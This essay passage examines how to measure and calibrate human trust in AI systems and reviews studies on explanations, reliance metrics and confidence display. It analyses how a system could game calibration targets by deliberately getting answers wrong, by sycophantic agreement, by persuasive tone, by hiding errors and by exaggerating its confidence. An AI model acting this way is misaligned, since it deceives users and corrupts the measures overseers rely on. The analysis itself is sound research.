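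The AI also responded to how much people trusted it, not to whether that trust matched its reliability. It would raise doubts with someone whose trust was 9 out of 10 even if it were right 99% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with reliability in future work. They also warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people. A system could use these estimates to target persuasion at moments of low trust, when it would gain the most.

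### Do calibration methods work?

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications on attempts to calibrate trust. It included only studies that compared trust with what the system could do, because a rise in trust after an explanation does not by itself show that trust is better calibrated. Many methods looked promising, but weaknesses in how researchers measured calibration often made the results hard to interpret. All the studies took place online or in a laboratory, so they provide little evidence about trust among people who use a system at work for months. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on whether the competing measures of appropriate reliance are valid in different domains.

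*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) divides the methods into giving people information, making them think harder and training them. The information is often an explanation of the AI's answer, but explanations have a poor record. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people's decisions were about as good with explanations as without them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment that may help explain this. People took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

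Explanations can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples similar to the case in question switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But they were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues had a better result when they asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half of the participants saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlighting and 30% without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was similar in both groups, at 69% and 72%. Average trust was also similar, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed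 the improvement.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) cites an earlier experiment that found good calibration may not be enough to improve decisions. Someone who knows that an answer has a 60% chance of being right can improve on it only if they know something the AI doesn't or can check it.

### Can a system game calibration?

Let R be a system's reliability and T the share of its answers that users expect to be right. The simplest calibration target is to minimize the gap between T and R. If R is 0.8 and T is 0.9, extra charm that raises T widens the gap, although it would still count as an improvement under a target of maximum trust. This is an advantage over maximizing measured trust, because persuasion stops helping once T reaches R.

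But if R is 0.95 and T is 0.8, the system can also close the gap by getting more answers wrong. (The simulated robot that failed on purpose had the opposite problem, because people trusted it too much.) The target also doesn't measure usefulness. A system with a reliability of 0.6 and trust of 0.6 has no gap, so it scores better than one with a reliability of 0.95 and trust of 0.8. If people followed both systems on 1,000 questions, they would get about 600 right answers from the first and 950 from the second.

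A developer could also adjust a chatbot's tone until users' average trust matched the chatbot's reliability. This trust would be calibrated but not warranted, because it would come from the tone.

A developer can also improve the score by choosing which cases count. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and the developer can check 800 of them. Of those 800, 90% are right, but only 50% of the other 200 are, so the chatbot is right 82% of the time overall. If users expect 90% of its answers to be right, the developer will see perfect calibration even though users trust the chatbot too much.

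Case-by-case measures have similar weaknesses. In the scan example, the doctor kept a wrong answer three times when the program was right. If the program had seen the doctor's first answers and simply agreed with those three, the cases would have dropped out of the calculation. Sycophancy would therefore have raised relative AI reliance from 75% to 100% without adding any correct answers.

Persuasion can also raise a score for appropriate reliance if the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode 37.7% of wrong recommendations with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of test cases and a more confident tone makes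 people 5 points more likely to follow it every time. The share of cases in which they respond correctly rises by

(0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 5) = 3 points,

even though they have learned nothing about when to follow it.

Defenders of calibrated trust can reply that reliability matters too, and that developers should make a system as reliable as they can and then help people judge it. A score can combine both goals by multiplying the gap by some weight and subtracting the result from the system's reliability. With a weight of 0.5, the more useful system scores 0.95 − 0.075 = 0.875 and the other scores 0.6. However, the weight has to stay below 1. At a weight of 2, the more useful system scores 0.65, and its developers could raise this to 0.8 by cutting its reliability to 0.8.

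Schemmer and colleagues instead judge reliance by its results, calling it appropriate if the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. But a worse AI can make this test easier to pass. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 95% and the two together 93%, they fail the test because the AI does better alone. If the AI's accuracy drops to 75% and their joint accuracy to 78%, they pass. Rewarding joint accuracy would avoid this problem, but the target would then be good decisions rather than calibrated trust.

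Missing ground truth is a harder problem, because every version of the target depends on a way to tell when the system is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Some of the strongest evidence of rewarded sycophancy comes from this kind of advice. A developer could let users decide which answers were right, but then a convincing mistake would count as both trusted and correct. Training on human approval made Wen and colleagues' models better at producing such mistakes. Changing the target therefore helps most where developers can check answers, which is also where users are most likely to find mistakes themselves.

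### Exaggeration that improves decisions

Calibration and good decisions can conflict. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had people identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income level. Participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then revise. The advice averaged earlier participants' answers, and its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but people changed their response only about half the time.

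Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people would use the advice, and then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would make their final answers most accurate. If p is the real confidence, the display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)), where A = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 shows the advice's real confidence. Setting both to 1 would show a real confidence of 60% as 80%. The recommended answer is the same whatever the values.

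The best settings exaggerated the advice's confidence. In tests with 50 new American participants per task, exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly every task. Among British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when Vodrahalli and colleagues combined the two countries' results.

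Exaggerating the advice's confidence helped because the advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it. It was right about 90% of the time for paintings, compared with 64% for people on their own. The same exaggeration would do harm if people were usually more accurate than the advice. Participants also never learned which answers were correct. Over several months, users might notice that advice presented as nearly certain was often wrong, and start to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and do not recommend it for practical use.

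A defender of calibrated trust could point out that Vodrahalli and colleagues distorted the stated confidence, and that people's trust may have become better calibrated as a result. If people give good advice too little weight, overstating the confidence behind it may bring their reliance closer to what the advice deserves. But training a system to produce calibrated trust would then reward it for misstating its confidence whenever people respond badly to the true figure, so calibrated trust does not guarantee honesty.

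### How accurately do people judge trustworthiness?

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose studying how accurately people assess a system's trustworthiness instead of how well they calibrate their trust. They note that researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, a match between trust and a feature such as accuracy, or following advice only when it is right. They find the second meaning unclear, because trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, and it is hard to say how much willingness corresponds to 90% accuracy. Two people may both know that a tax program is 90% accurate, but only one may be willing to depend on it.

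In Schlicker and colleagues' account, people judge a system from cues, such as its past errors or a certificate. The judgment is accurate only if the relevant cues are available and people notice and interpret them properly. They distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the facts, from a justified one, which makes good use of the available cues. A doctor may reasonably trust a program that does badly on one kind of scan if nothing on the screen reveals this. The doctor is not to blame in that case, and the remedy is to provide better evidence.

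This distinction is useful because a system that hides its errors can make users' trust justified but inaccurate. Aiming for accurate assessments would not reward hiding errors, and would encourage developers to give people evidence, as O'Neill recommends for institutions. The accuracy of users' assessments is also easier to measure than a match between trust and accuracy. A developer could ask users to predict how many of 20 tasks the system will complete correctly, then compare their predictions with the results.

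But this target also needs ground truth, and a useless system that everyone knows to be useless would get a perfect score. Many cues come from companies and certifiers, who may want to persuade people. Schlicker and colleagues propose a theoretical model but do not test it, so it is not yet clear how much users' judgments would improve.

### Rewarding outcomes and monitoring trust

Developers who can verify results could reward those results instead of trust. They could reward a travel assistant when the hotel has a record of the booking, and a diagnostic program when later tests confirm its diagnosis. Convincing the user would then earn no reward by itself. Wen and colleagues had some success with a reward of this kind. Where verification is good, this answers the Goodhart argument more directly than calibrated trust does.

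Verified outcomes are still proxies, since a program can pass its tests and contain a fault they don't cover. The system's incentives also depend on whose outcomes are rewarded. Vodrahalli and colleagues optimized people's final decisions, which rewarded the system for exaggerating its confidence. Rewarding only the correctness of the system's own answers would remove that incentive, but would give the system no reason to help people notice its remaining mistakes. Many conversations, such as those about whether to leave a partner, have no result that a developer could verify.

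Developers could also measure trust without training on it or using it to choose what to release. The measure is then more likely to stay informative, because nobody is selecting systems that score well on it. If trust rises after an update but auditors find no improvement in accuracy, something else has changed, perhaps the tone.

Calibrated trust would still be a rough guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less. Lower trust may therefore mean that users are checking more carefully, and a company that treated every fall in trust as a fault could discourage them from doing so.

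The harder problem is that people who can see the measure may start choosing updates to improve it, as OpenAI's managers did with users' reactions to ChatGPT. To avoid this, a team that sees an unexplained change in trust would have to check the system's answers and judge any fix by whether the answers improved, not by whether trust returned to its earlier level.
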